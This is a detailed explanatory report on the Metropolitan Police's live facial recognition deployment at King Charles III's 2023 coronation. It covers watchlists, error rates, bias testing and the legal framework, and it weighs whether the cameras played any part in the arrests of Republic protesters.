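# Live facial recognition at the 2023 coronation of King Charles III

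## How does live facial recognition work, and what rules bound the Met in 2023?

On 6 May 2023, the day of King Charles III's coronation, the Metropolitan Police Service (the Met), London's main police force, used live facial recognition (LFR) in central London. LFR is software that compares people's faces with a list of wanted faces as they walk past a camera. The same day, officers arrested six members of Republic, which campaigns for an elected head of state, on suspicion of going equipped to "lock on", a protest tactic in which people attach themselves to objects or each other so that they are hard to move. Police later released all six without charge, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *No political pressure to crack down on coronation protesters*. People often tell the two events as one story, but they still argue over whether the events are connected. That depends partly on what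 the cameras could do and whom the law allowed police to look for.

### From watchlist to street stop

Every deployment starts with a watchlist, the set of face images that the system compares with the faces of passers-by. Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's director of intelligence, explained the procedure to MPs less than three weeks after the coronation, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Staff begin with an "intelligence case", the reason for putting cameras in a particular place on a particular day. They pick the types of crime that fit this case, then gather images of people who are wanted by the police or courts and seem likely to be in the area. Chiswick said she would not put someone from Newcastle on a list for Camden, in north London. A superintendent signs off the operation and the categories of people on the list. The Met's lists at the time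 usually held 8,000 or 9,000 faces, and the coronation's held just over 10,000.

*Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom* (Fussey and Murray, 2023) describes how police set up temporary cameras on the day, at a fixed spot and for a fixed period, usually on a van with a control centre. The cameras and the computers in the van form a closed system that does not include London's ordinary CCTV cameras, although Chiswick thought that linking them was probably technically possible. Signs stand ahead of the pavement that the cameras cover, and people may turn back.

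The software comes from the company NEC. *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a Court of Appeal judgment, describes how such a system works. Before a deployment, the system converts each watchlist image into a template, a set of numbers that describe the facial features. During the deployment, it finds faces in the live video, makes a template of each one and compares it with those on the list. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system raises an alert if the score reaches a preset threshold. Thresholds run from 0 to 1, and some police systems use 0.6, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. The score is a point on the software's own scale, so 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the faces match. A low threshold produces more false alerts, while a high one misses more wanted people.

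An alert sends two pictures to a nearby officer's phone, one from the watchlist and one from the camera. The officer compares them and decides whether to act. Chiswick stressed that officers are "not compelled to make the stop", and that an officer who thinks the match is correct starts with a conversation, not an arrest. Met staff whose faces are on a separate "blue list" walk past the cameras about every 40 minutes to check that the system is detecting people.

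If a face matches nobody, the system deletes its data at once, and the officers in the van see the face only blurred. The Met may keep a match for up to 31 days, or longer for a court case. It deletes the watchlist within 24 hours. These rules cover face data but not necessarily the video. The Court of Appeal recorded that South Wales Police, the other early user of LFR in Britain, deleted face templates immediately but kept the camera footage for 31 days.

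Deleting the watchlist protects the people on it, but it also means nobody can check its make-up afterwards. When the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked for a demographic breakdown, Chiswick answered that the Met had none and had no policing purpose for keeping the data needed to produce one. The Met gave much the same answer to a freedom of information request about the age, gender and ethnicity of people on its lists.

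### Two ways to count errors

The system's error rate depends heavily on the denominator. On 27 February 2020 the Met ran LFR at Oxford Circus, in London's main shopping district. The cameras scanned 8,600 faces and raised eight alerts, seven of them false. Big Brother Watch (2023), a British civil liberties group, uses the case to show how widely the two usual measures can differ. The Met divides false alerts by all faces scanned, which gives 0.08%, while Big Brother Watch divides them by all alerts, which gives 87.5%. The watchlist that day held almost 7,300 people, and officers questioned five people because of false alerts, as The Independent's *Facial recognition technology scans 13,200 people in London* reported.

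Both figures are right. With $N$ faces, $F$ false alerts and $T$ true ones, the Met's rate is $F/N$ and Big Brother Watch's is $F/(F+T)$. Only the latter depends on how many wanted people walk by. Suppose 30,000 people pass a camera that recognises nine in ten wanted people and raises one false alert per 6,000 faces, the rate the Met quoted in 2023. It will raise about five false alerts. If twenty wanted people pass, roughly a fifth of all alerts are false; if two pass, nearly three quarters are. The software has performed identically in both cases. The Met's rate is relevant to someone deciding whether to walk down the street, but is of little use to an officer who has received an alert or to the person about to be stopped.

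Big Brother Watch's table of Met deployments, from the first in August 2016 to the coronation, adds up to 150 false alerts and 27 true ones, so about 85% were false. The 2017 Notting Hill Carnival alone accounts for 95 of the false alerts. From January 2022 onwards, the table lists only 3 false alerts and 16 true ones. The group disputes some of those true alerts because its observers saw people trigger alerts without being stopped, and the Met sometimes recorded these alerts as correct without further checks.

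The two measures have since moved closer together. In the year to September 2025, the Met's cameras raised 2,077 alerts, according to Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*. The Metropolitan Police's *Live facial recognition helping to make the capital safer* reports that ten of these were false, out of more than three million faces, or 0.0003% of faces and about 0.5% of alerts.

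### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The figure of one false alert in 6,000 faces came from a study that the Met and South Wales Police commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory, a publicly funded measurement institute. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reported the results, which the police released a month before the coronation.

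The laboratory sent 405 volunteers, aged 12 to 76, through five real deployments in July and August 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Most came from agencies that supply film extras; the under-18s were police cadets. They mixed with the crowd, walked past the cameras repeatedly and had a badge scanned each time, so the researchers knew who should have appeared in the video and when. None was on the police's own watchlists. The researchers later replayed the footage through the same NEC software, using a test list of about 178,000 custody images with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. They used such a large list because false alerts are rare, and a list of normal size would have produced too few to analyse.

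The results show the price of each threshold:

| Threshold | Listed volunteers recognised | False alerts per face, 178,000 images | Estimate for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | none | under 0.004% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |

The researchers also tried looser settings for detecting faces at the software's default threshold of 0.60. Recognition rose to 89% and the false alert rate to 0.30%, or twelve false alerts in about 4,000 walks past the cameras, involving seven people. Mansfield then scaled the result to a watchlist of 10,000, assuming that the false alert rate shrinks in proportion to the list. Dividing 0.30% by 17.8 gives 0.017%, or about 1 in 6,000. For a list of 1,000, the estimate is 1 in 60,000. The Met's headline figure is therefore extrapolated from twelve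 errors and applies to one threshold and one list size. It is still a large improvement on the 1 in 1,000 that earlier versions of the software produced with smaller lists.

The system performed worse in crowds, recognising 91% of listed volunteers when the pavement was fairly clear and 85% when it was busy. On the busiest day it recognised only 77% of those shorter than 170 cm, probably because taller people blocked the camera's view.

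The study found a clear racial bias at low thresholds. At 0.56 the software falsely matched 33 volunteers, of whom 22 were Black and three were White, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks and White volunteers made 45%. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or higher, where the differences between ethnic groups were no longer statistically significant. But at 0.6 the software falsely matched only seven people (four Asian, three Black and no White), and a sample that small could easily miss a real difference. The study has the same problem with missed matches. At 0.6 the system recognised 83% of Black women on the list and about 90% of everyone else, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance. Mansfield acknowledged this to the MPs: "You could never show that there is no bias." He also told them he believed the thresholds that produced bias were outside those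 the Met had been using.

Police and campaigners both found support in these numbers. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) emphasised that some settings produced no significant difference between groups. Big Brother Watch, responding on the day of publication, said the study confirmed race and sex biases that police could use settings to mitigate. On race these are nearly the same finding, and what matters in practice is the threshold police choose. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records that by January 2026 the Met was running its cameras at a threshold of 0.64, with watchlists of more than 16,800. But eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*; the Met replied that the sample was very small.

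### The law in 2023

Parliament had passed no statute on facial recognition. Chiswick told MPs that the Met operated "under common law, primarily", with a "patchwork" of legislation and codes underneath. Common law, the body of rules judges have developed through their decisions, gives the police a general power to gather and store information to prevent and detect crime. It does not authorise intrusive methods such as entering private property.

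General statutes limit that power. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, the police may interfere with a person's private life only in accordance with the law and in proportion to a legitimate aim. The Data Protection Act 2018 treats face templates as sensitive data, which police may process only where strictly necessary for law enforcement, and requires them to assess the risks to people's rights. The Metropolitan Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* tells staff to review it before every deployment. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, which the government issued in 2013, calls for human intervention before any decision that harms someone. Police had to take the Code into account, but breaking it did not in itself expose them to legal proceedings, and the commissioner who promoted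 it had no power to enforce it.

A case against South Wales Police clarified how these rules applied to LFR. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the force's cameras had scanned his face twice in Cardiff, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. The exhibition had attracted disorder in earlier years, and the police watchlist included people arrested there the previous year. Bridges lost in the Divisional Court in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously upheld three of his five grounds of appeal.

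Bridges succeeded mainly on the ground that the force's policies gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. One policy let officers list "other persons where intelligence is required", which, the Court of Appeal observed, could cover anyone of interest to the police. On location, the force could point only to a description of where it had already used the system, from concerts to indoor arenas. The court therefore held that the interference with Bridges's private life was not "in accordance with the law", and that the force's data protection assessment was deficient because it had assumed otherwise. The force had also breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, though the judges said they had seen no clear evidence that it was.

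Bridges lost on proportionality because the benefits of LFR were potentially great and its impact on him was minor, according to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020). His lawyers argued that the court should also count the impact on everyone else the cameras had scanned. The judges refused, calling the balance "not a question of simple multiplication". On that reasoning, a very large crowd does not by itself make a deployment disproportionate. However, the judges were ruling on two particular deployments, and they accepted that a challenge to a general policy might require a court to weigh the effect on everyone.

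The ruling left police free to use LFR if they wrote better rules, and the judges accepted that a force's own published policies could count as law for this purpose. In March 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional guidance for forces in England and Wales, issued national guidance on who may go on a watchlist and when police may use the cameras. The UK government's *Government Response to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's letter* argues that this guidance repaired the faults the court had found. The House of Lords committee to which it was replying wanted primary legislation instead. (A later challenge to the Met's own policy failed in April 2026, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*.)

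The College's categories include suspects, people wanted on warrants, and missing or vulnerable people. They also include anyone the police have reasonable grounds to suspect is about to commit an offence, if an officer of at least superintendent rank approves. The Lords committee called such judgements "most sensitive" and asked whether someone outside the police should approve the lists. The government answered that the police are best placed to decide.

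## Whom did the Met look for at the coronation, and whom did it find?

On 3 May 2023, three days before the coronation, the Met announced that it intended to use LFR in central London. The cameras would be a small part of Operation Golden Orb, the force's policing operation for the event. IFSEC Global's *Met Police announces intention to use live facial recognition at Coronation* (2023) reported that the whole operation would involve more than 29,000 officer deployments over the build-up and the bank holiday weekend. The watchlist would cover people who officers believed posed a risk to public safety. The Met said these could include wanted criminals or offenders under strict licence conditions, the Jersey Evening Post reported. Licence conditions are the rules people must follow while they serve the last part of a prison sentence in the community. People who follow them are not wanted, so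 the list the Met described before the event could include people who were not wanted.

### The cameras

On the day, the Met ran three vans at three locations, one of them near Buckingham Palace. When a member of the public later asked what hours the cameras had run, the force refused to answer because criminals might use the information to plan around its tactics. It has since become more open, and its record for 2026 gives the length of each deployment to the minute.

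The software took pictures only from the vans' cameras. Some of the press described a far bigger operation, and The Next Web's *Controversial AI tech deployed at King's coronation* (2023) wrongly said that the software had scanned footage from "central London's almost 1 million CCTV cameras". When the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Chiswick whether every CCTV camera across London was primed to look for people on the watchlist, she answered "Absolutely not". The Metropolitan Police also told a freedom of information requester that it held nothing on "video analytics" of CCTV for that weekend, because it had used LFR instead.

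Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, wrote in the group's *Britain is sleepwalking into a Beijing-style surveillance nightmare* (2023) that a new set of AI cameras made by the Chinese company Hikvision had scanned the procession. She described them as separate from the police's facial recognition.

The figure of three vans covers only the Met's open use of facial recognition. When asked about the coronation, the Met would neither confirm nor deny that it or anyone else had used the technology covertly, citing national security and law enforcement, and said nobody should take its answer as a sign either way. Police forces commonly answer questions about covert methods this way, so the refusal is very weak evidence of a hidden system.

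### The watchlist

Chiswick told MPs that the coronation list of just over 10,000 people included "some fixated individuals" who the Met knew were going to attend and might do harm. She did not define the term, which in British policing usually means people obsessed with a public figure or a personal grievance, often in a way linked to mental illness. Since 2006 a joint police and health service unit, the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, has assessed people who fixate on politicians and the royal family. Some of them commit offences such as stalking or making threats, but fixation itself is not a crime.

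Later in the same hearing, Chiswick gave a different account of how the Met makes its lists. Explaining why she had no demographic breakdown, she said that the force chose crime types rather than named people, and that the list followed from those. This is hard to reconcile with her remark about the coronation. A search for everyone wanted for robbery in an area can return thousands of names that no officer had in mind. But no crime type corresponds to "people we know are coming and are worried about", so someone must have selected those people individually. Chiswick came close to acknowledging this when she told another MP that there were reasons why "those crime types or individuals" were on the list. Most of the 10,000 probably came from searches by crime type, with officers adding a smaller number by name.

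The national guidance of 2022 allowed the police to list people who were not wanted for any offence. A fixated person might count as vulnerable or as someone about to commit an offence, although Chiswick's phrase, "potentially do harm", sounds like a lower bar than reasonable grounds to suspect an imminent crime. The Met also took a broad view of its powers. A spokesman told Byline Times' *Revealed* (2023) that the force could use LFR if it had intelligence that people attending an event had "previously been engaged in criminal activity", a test that many people with nothing outstanding against them would meet.

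By 2026 the Met was compiling its watchlists mainly from custody images, the photographs police take of people they arrest, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Images from CCTV footage were not accurate enough to use. If the same was true in 2023, most people on the coronation list had been arrested at some point, though not necessarily charged or convicted.

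### What the Met would not or could not disclose

Members of the public asked the Met several times, in varying words, how many of the 10,000 were wanted and how many were included for some other reason. The Met gave a different answer each time.

One requester asked why people were on the coronation list and how many were listed for each reason. The Metropolitan Police withheld this as personal data in *Freedom of information request reference no: 01.FOI.23.030261*, saying disclosure would be unfair to the people concerned. That is a strange reason to withhold totals, because personal data means information about an identifiable person, and a statement that, say, 6,000 people were wanted on court warrants would identify none of them. The exemption makes more sense for very small categories, where outsiders might guess who was meant, but the Met could have merged those or left them out.

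Another requester asked about LFR at protests between January 2022 and October 2023, including how many people on each list were not wanted for arrest. The Metropolitan Police referred the requester to its published deployment records. Judging by the 2026 version, these give the size of each list and a general purpose such as "Crime Hotspot", but do not separate wanted people from others. When someone asked for that split for a deployment in 2024, the Metropolitan Police said it no longer had the information because it had deleted the list, and that it would have refused anyway, this time on law enforcement grounds.

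One requester asked the Metropolitan Police how many of the "persons of interest" that weekend were known protesters, and which campaign groups they belonged to. The force replied, "No information is held." This does not establish that there were no protesters on the list. The requester had asked about CCTV analytics, which the Met had not used. In response to several other questions, the force gave information about live facial recognition instead, but it did not do so here. Even if the answer does cover live facial recognition, the list could have contained no protesters, or many whom nobody had labelled as protesters.

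No one can now check who was on the watchlist, because the Met has deleted it. Its size is still on record, as are the alerts and arrests, but the names, the faces and the reason for including each person are not. Chiswick told MPs that the force could not lawfully keep a watchlist once it had served its purpose. That explains why the Met deletes the faces, but it doesn't explain well why there are no totals for each category of person. Officers could count the people in each category before deleting the list, and the count would contain no faces or names.

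Chiswick also did not describe any outside check on the list while it existed. When the Labour MP Graham Stringer asked whether anybody verified the force's claims about its technology, she cited the National Physical Laboratory's study. The laboratory had tested the software's accuracy but had not examined whom the Met chose to look for.

### Two alerts and one or two arrests

The cameras raised two alerts on coronation day. Chiswick told MPs that both were correct. Big Brother Watch, which disputes some of the Met's other results, lists the same numbers.

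Accounts of the results do not agree. On 17 May Matt Twist, the Met's temporary assistant commissioner for operations, told a Home Affairs Committee session on the policing of public protest that LFR at three locations had "led to two arrests". He said one suspect was wanted for breaching a sexual offence prevention order, a court order restricting what a sex offender may do, after an original offence of rape, and the other was arrested for going equipped to steal. A week later Chiswick gave the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee figures for the whole year so far. The Met had sent out vans six times, three of them for the coronation, and had made two arrests from four true alerts. In the other two cases officers had identified the person correctly but decided an arrest was unnecessary.

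A Met spokesperson then gave a third version in The Independent's *Wanted sex offender caught on facial recognition camera at King Charles coronation*, saying the technology had led to one arrest on the day. Officers had arrested a 33-year-old man at Green Park who was wanted on recall to prison for breaching a sexual offences prevention order and for not paying fines. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (October 2023) also mentioned only this man.

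Chiswick's total fits either account. The four true alerts were two at the coronation and two in April, one in Camden and one in Islington. If Twist was right, both coronation alerts led to arrests and neither April alert did. If the later statement was right, one coronation alert and one April alert led to arrests. The later statement seems more likely to be right because it is more specific and the Met had had more time to check its records. Police also usually discover the offence of going equipped to steal by finding tools on someone, so officers working near a van may have made that arrest without help from the software. Twist could then have counted it because it happened at an LFR location. This is a guess, and the Met does not appear to have explained the difference.

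The number of alerts that led to arrests has some bearing on the claim of perfect accuracy. If both did, custody checks would have confirmed both identities. If only one did, the other counts as a true alert because officers recorded it as one, and Big Brother Watch has complained that the Met sometimes recorded alerts as true without further checks.

In either case, facial recognition contributed very little to the day's policing. Twist counted 64 arrests over the weekend, and LFR led to at most two of them. None of these accounts mentions the cameras finding a fixated person or anyone who threatened the King. The man at Green Park belonged to the most ordinary category on the list, people already wanted by the police or courts.

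### How many faces?

The cameras scanned 68,000 people at the coronation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police employ facial recognition at Beyonce concert despite mounting criticism*. Such figures are estimates of how many people walked through the area the cameras covered. Carlo, writing three days later, also referred to "tens of thousands", but then claimed that "hundreds of thousands" of people had been part of a police line-up. The smaller number is the right one for people whose faces were scanned. IFSEC Global reported that organisers expected a crowd of around 1.2 million. If that many came, the cameras scanned about 6% of them.

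Byline Times reported in November 2023 that the Met had scanned an estimated 247,764 faces in 13 deployments that year, leading to 12 arrests. The coronation accounted for about 27% of those faces and one or two of the arrests.

The absence of false alerts at the coronation is surprising. At the Met's quoted rate of one false alert per 6,000 faces, scanning 68,000 faces should have produced about eleven. If errors occur independently, the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 80,000. Byline Times also reported that the Met's data showed no false alerts in all of 2023, when the quoted rate would imply about 41. The quoted rate therefore almost certainly did not describe how the system was running.

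A stricter threshold is the most likely explanation. The figure of 1 in 6,000 came from a test at 0.60. The National Physical Laboratory's estimates suggest that a threshold of 0.62 or 0.64 would produce fewer than three false alerts in a crowd of 68,000, and quite possibly none. But a stricter threshold also misses more people on the watchlist, and the Met can't count them the way it can count people stopped by mistake.

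Even allowing for misses, two true alerts is a small number. According to the Home Office, two Friday nights in Soho, a nightlife district, produced six true alerts and five arrests in August 2023. The first four deployments in the Metropolitan Police record for 2026, at ordinary shopping streets in outer and west London, scanned about 61,000 faces, slightly fewer than the coronation deployment. They produced 33 alerts, all of which the Met counted as true, and 15 arrests. The 2026 watchlists were about two thirds longer than the coronation's, which explains only a little of the gap. The rest probably has more to do with who was in front of the cameras, since a crowd that had travelled from all over the country to watch a royal procession was unlikely to include many Londoners wanted for robbery.

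### Was it the largest deployment ever?

Before the event, Pete Fussey, an academic who advised the government's biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, predicted that it would probably be the Met's biggest LFR operation and the largest seen in Europe, IFSEC Global reported. Afterwards, in *The Commissioner discusses the new era for live facial recognition* (2023), the commissioner called it the largest public deployment of AI-driven policing technology in British history, "possibly even in world history". Carlo wrote that it was widely thought to be the biggest such operation in the West. None of them gave a number of faces to support the claim.

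By that measure, the Met had already run a larger deployment. Its cameras scanned about 100,000 faces at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2017, according to Biometric Update's *Critics pan planned police use of facial recognition during King Charles coronation*. But that deployment lasted two days, while the coronation's lasted one. If the carnival scans were split evenly, they came to about 50,000 a day, so the coronation may have set a single-day record. The claim about world history is unsupported, and Carlo's own article said this kind of policing was more common in Beijing.

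The coronation and the carnival differed far more in their errors than in their size. The carnival cameras raised 95 false alerts and one true one. At the same rate, the coronation would have produced about 65 false alerts, and officers would have spent much of the day approaching the wrong people. The coronation's scale soon stopped being exceptional. In the year to September 2025, the Met scanned more than three million faces, or about as many every eight days as it had at the coronation.

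### Deterrence

Chiswick told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that arrests were only part of the benefit, and she gave the coronation as an example of deterrence. The Met had publicised the cameras widely in advance partly for this reason. Deterrence is plausible here, because someone who is due back in prison and reads that the police will be scanning faces near the palace has a good reason to stay away.

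But the Met offered no evidence that this happened. Stringer asked whether the force could show that the technology had led to more arrests and convictions. Chiswick replied that more arrests were not really the purpose, and that the force was still working out how else to evaluate the benefits. Byline Times later asked whether the Met had credible intelligence about any offence that the coronation deployment had deterred. The spokesman responded with a statement about the right to protest and gave no example.

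The small number of alerts does not show whether listed people stayed away or came and never passed a van. As a rough calculation, if the cameras saw 6% of the crowd and recognised 85% of the listed people they saw, they would have recognised about one in twenty of the listed people present. Two true alerts would then be normal for a crowd containing about forty listed people. If the crowd was half a million, the cameras would have seen a larger share of it, and the estimate falls to about seventeen. Both estimates are little more than guesses because they rest on two alerts, but dozens of listed people could easily have come to central London that day despite the announcement, as the man at Green Park did.

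Even a measured fall in crime would be hard to credit to the three camera vans, because thousands of police officers lined the same streets. The Met also put up signs in front of the cameras, so a wanted person who worried about being scanned could have come anyway and taken another route.

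## Did facial recognition play a part in the arrests of Republic protesters?

Facial recognition probably played no part in the arrests, and no public evidence links the cameras to them. Matt Twist of the Met and Graham Smith, Republic's chief executive, gave the Home Affairs Committee conflicting accounts of the arrests, but neither mentioned a face match. Twist separately listed two arrests that did involve facial recognition, neither of them related to protest. One was for breaching a court order and the other was for going equipped to steal, a theft offence with a name similar to "going equipped to lock on".

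The Met's figures also rule out a connection between the cameras and the arrests. The cameras raised two alerts all day, while officers arrested six people at Republic's van. Whichever of the Met's accounts is right, each alert led either to an arrest for another matter or to no arrest.

People connect facial recognition with the arrests partly because of the timing. On 3 May, the Met announced the cameras and a new protest law came into force. The Met also warned on Twitter that day that it would tolerate very little disruption, from protesters or anyone else, as Marianne Colbran recounts on the London School of Economics' politics blog.

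### A law three days old

The Public Order Act 2023 received Royal Assent, the last step in making a law, at about 2.30 pm on 2 May and took effect at midnight. It made locking on an offence if it causes, or could cause, serious disruption and the person intends this or is reckless about it. It also created the offence of being equipped for locking on, for which officers arrested the Republic members. People commit this offence if they carry an object anywhere except inside a home and intend that they or someone else may use it to lock on. The maximum penalty is a fine.

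Almost any lock, strap or roll of tape could count as a lock-on device, so guilt depends almost entirely on intention. Smith told the MPs that he had come to the hearing with five such devices: a tie, a watch, a belt and two shoelaces. Twist agreed that the object alone was not enough and said officers had to judge it by context, including intelligence and what the group was doing.

Chris Noble, who led on protest for the National Police Chiefs' Council, told the committee why police wanted a preventive power. He said that before a protest at a G7 summit, officers had stopped people on the road who had bamboo poles and other items that the officers suspected were for locking on. The officers had to let the group continue until it committed an offence, and by then the disruption was much greater.

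Police had very little time to learn the new law. Twist said the Met was not sure that every sergeant and inspector would fully understand it, so officers could use it at the coronation only if they notified a bronze commander, the officer in charge of one part of the operation. The commander for the area heard about the Republic arrests, but Twist did not know whether she had the Met's earlier discussions with Republic in mind.

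### The van in St Martin's Lane

Republic had discussed its plans with the police for months. Smith wrote to the Met's commissioner in January, met senior officers on 8 February and 24 March, and stayed in touch with a liaison officer by phone and email. By Smith's account, Republic told the police how many placards it would bring and what they would say, and supplied a map of its protests. When officers worried that its three-metre flags might fall onto the procession route, Republic agreed to keep them at the back of the crowd. Smith said the police had no concerns about the plans up to 5 May.

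The Home Office had also written to Republic on 27 April to explain the coming law. Smith found the letter intimidating. Noble believed the department had sent similar letters before an earlier protest law, because that one had also come into force soon after Parliament passed it.

On coronation morning Smith reached Trafalgar Square at 6 am. Several officers, including a bronze commander, approached him at once. They seemed hostile, so he texted the liaison officer to complain. He then met a colleague who was bringing the placards by van, and they parked in St Martin's Lane, just north of the square. As soon as they opened the back, Smith said, a large group of officers surrounded them. He tried twice to phone the liaison officer, and the second time a policeman took the phone from his hand. Smith also gave the name of a superintendent he had met and thought the policeman recognised it,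 but the policeman said it did not matter.

The officers found twelve luggage straps with combination locks in the van and arrested six people. An MP told the Commons three days later that police had held them from 7 am until after 11 pm, according to Parallel Parliament's *Coronation* (2023). Twist said the delay arose because five of the six had the same legal adviser, so officers had to interview them one after another. But Smith said that the solicitor arrived at about 1 pm and that his own interview, the first, was at 6 pm, so sharing a solicitor does not explain the five-hour wait before it.

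Smith also said that officers arrested him again while he was in custody, for conspiracy to cause a public nuisance. He believed they did this because a Met press statement had wrongly given that offence as the reason for his first arrest.

On 8 May the Met told the six that it would take no further action and expressed "regret". The Herald reported that a chief inspector and two other officers visited Smith that evening and apologised in person. Twist told MPs that the force itself regretted that the six had missed their chance to protest, but that the arrests were lawful and "what we have not said is an apology".

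Smith insisted that the Met had arrested eight Republic members, not six. Smith spoke of six people at the police station and separately said that officers had arrested two people with megaphones, which may explain the difference. Twist was not aware of any arrests among the protesters in Trafalgar Square.

### Why did officers stop the van?

Twist defended the arrests by citing intelligence, which the Met had by late on Friday 5 May, of a "concerted attempt to disrupt the coronation procession". The Met feared that people would spray monuments, run onto the route or frighten the horses with loud noise, and was worried enough to brief the Home Secretary and the Mayor of London. Commanders told officers to be extremely vigilant and proactive. Twist argued that, in this context, a dozen heavy straps near the route gave officers reasonable grounds for suspicion, which he called "quite a low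 threshold" and much lower than the standard for a charge. He said he had never seen anyone fasten placards with combination locks, and that these straps were still in sealed plastic bags, so nobody had yet used them for that.

Smith said the straps were for holding bundles of placards onto two hired trolleys, and that he had thrown them into the van in their packaging. He said Republic had bought them only in the last few days, when the 600 placards arrived and proved awkward to move, so the police had not heard about them. He had picked them on Amazon mainly because they were yellow, like the rest of Republic's equipment. He also said that they were easy to cut and could not hold a person in place, and that the police had since accepted this.

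The two men also disagreed about the intelligence. Smith said there could be none about Republic, because no member had ever written or said anything that suggested a plan to break the law. Twist did not directly contradict this. When he described the threat to the procession, he named Just Stop Oil, a climate campaign known for blocking roads. When an MP pointed out that Republic had no history of locking on, he talked about the straps and the general threat but cited no intelligence about Republic. So there may well have been a real plot to disrupt the procession but no intelligence that Republic was part of it. In that case, the grounds for suspecting these six people were little more than the straps, the place and the time.

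Adam Wagner, a barrister who gave evidence alongside Smith, pointed out that for an arrest to be lawful, the officer must think it necessary as well as have a reasonable suspicion. Smith's best argument was that the arrests were unnecessary, because the procession was about four hours away and officers could have called the liaison team or confiscated the straps.

Smith also told the committee that officers had detained the group for a search while the straps were still out of sight in the van. If so, the straps can't have prompted the stop, though they may explain the arrest. A camera alert could in theory have prompted it, but there are more ordinary explanations. Officers had just had a tense exchange with Smith in Trafalgar Square, and a van was unloading near the route on a morning when police were looking for people with equipment. Republic had also told the Met where it would be and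 when, so police didn't need facial recognition to find Smith. By his account, the officers he first met did not seem to know who he was.

Smith suspected that the police had come to the van intending to detain the group, and he asked the committee to find out whether there had been political interference. Twist said there had been none. Even if Smith was right about their intentions, the officers could have planned the arrests using what Republic had told them.

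Twist thought that better contact between the arresting officers and the liaison teams might have changed the outcome. The operation had nine geographic sectors and 51 radio channels, plus about 80 more for protecting dignitaries. But he said confirmation from a liaison officer would not have ruled out an arrest, because some groups mislead the police.

### The rest of the 64

The six were among 64 arrests the Met made that day. Of these, 52 involved fears of disruption, and 28 of those were of Just Stop Oil protesters, according to the London Assembly's *Q&A with Met Police on Coronation policing* (2023). Twist said officers had also found people with white paint in plastic bottles, wearing high-visibility jackets that could pass for stewards' clothing but had the logo of the animal rights group Animal Rising on the sleeves. He counted eight arrests for other offences, such as carrying weapons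 or drugs, and the two he attributed to facial recognition. Together with the 52, these make 62, so his list left out two arrests.

Some of the people arrested had no connection with any protest. In the early hours of 6 May, officers in Soho stopped three volunteers from Night Stars, a Westminster City Council scheme that helps people get home safely after a night out. The volunteers wore vests with the Met's own logo. Police had intelligence that someone would use rape alarms to frighten the horses, and the volunteers had three or four alarms between them in kits for helping people whose drinks had been spiked. An inspector phoned the council to check, but its duty officer had not heard of the scheme. Police released the volunteers just after 4 pm. Officers also mistakenly arrested Alice Chambers, an Australian royal fan.

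At about 10.30 that morning, some 20 officers entered a meeting space in Haggerston, five miles from the route, where Animal Rising was about to hold a training session, Byline Times reported in May 2023. The officers said they had intelligence about Just Stop Oil. Hodge Jones & Allen, the law firm representing nine of those present, said in *Nine Women Arrested For Planning To Disrupt The King's Coronation* that Just Stop Oil used the same building but that no intelligence linked the women to the group.

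Nothing in these cases suggests that software mistook one face for another. The police had intelligence about a group, a building or a type of object, and they applied it to people who happened to fit. How they found each person is less clear. Suzie Melvin, one of the volunteers, said the arresting officer told her that police had been looking specifically for the Night Stars and had learned that the group was in Soho Square. She did not say who had told the police.

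### What the public record cannot exclude

The Met's figures do not cover any covert use of live cameras. The force has kept the hours of its open deployment secret, so nobody outside it can tell whether the cameras were on when officers stopped the van.

The police can also use retrospective facial recognition, which compares a face in an existing photograph or recording with stored police images. In response to a freedom of information request about protests from January 2022 to October 2023, the Metropolitan Police said it used this method to identify people suspected of offences, "not for people who exercise their democratic rights to protest lawfully". It refused to say how often it did so, partly because the number might show "how much (or not) the system is being used".

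Retrospective searches probably do not explain the arrests at the van, because officers already had the six people in front of them. Police might have searched pictures of previous protests beforehand to learn who attended them, or searched footage from coronation day afterwards to identify people who had not been arrested. Nothing published shows that the Met ran either kind of search on Republic protesters, but its answer does not rule this out.

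The intelligence is also secret. The Metropolitan Police refused a request for a copy, citing four grounds that included the risk to investigations and to people's safety. The public cannot know whether a face match contributed to the warnings that officers received on the Friday night.

### What happened to the cases

In June 2023 the Met hinted to the London Assembly that it might apologise to some of the people it had arrested, Byline Times reported. Smith was unimpressed because the force was still defending the arrests.

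The Met announced the results of its investigations that August. The Irish News reported that 36 of the 64 people faced no charge or fine, half of them because there was too little evidence for a realistic chance of conviction. The Met had referred another 21 to prosecutors, 20 of them on suspicion of conspiracy to cause a public nuisance. Five people already faced charges, one received a penalty notice, and one went to court on an unrelated warrant.

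Twist again defended the arrests, citing three people whom officers had found near the route at night with glue, Allen keys and an activist group's banner. They were not charged either, but there were much stronger grounds to suspect them than to suspect the Night Stars. So although 56% of those arrested faced no further action, their arrests were not necessarily all unjustified.

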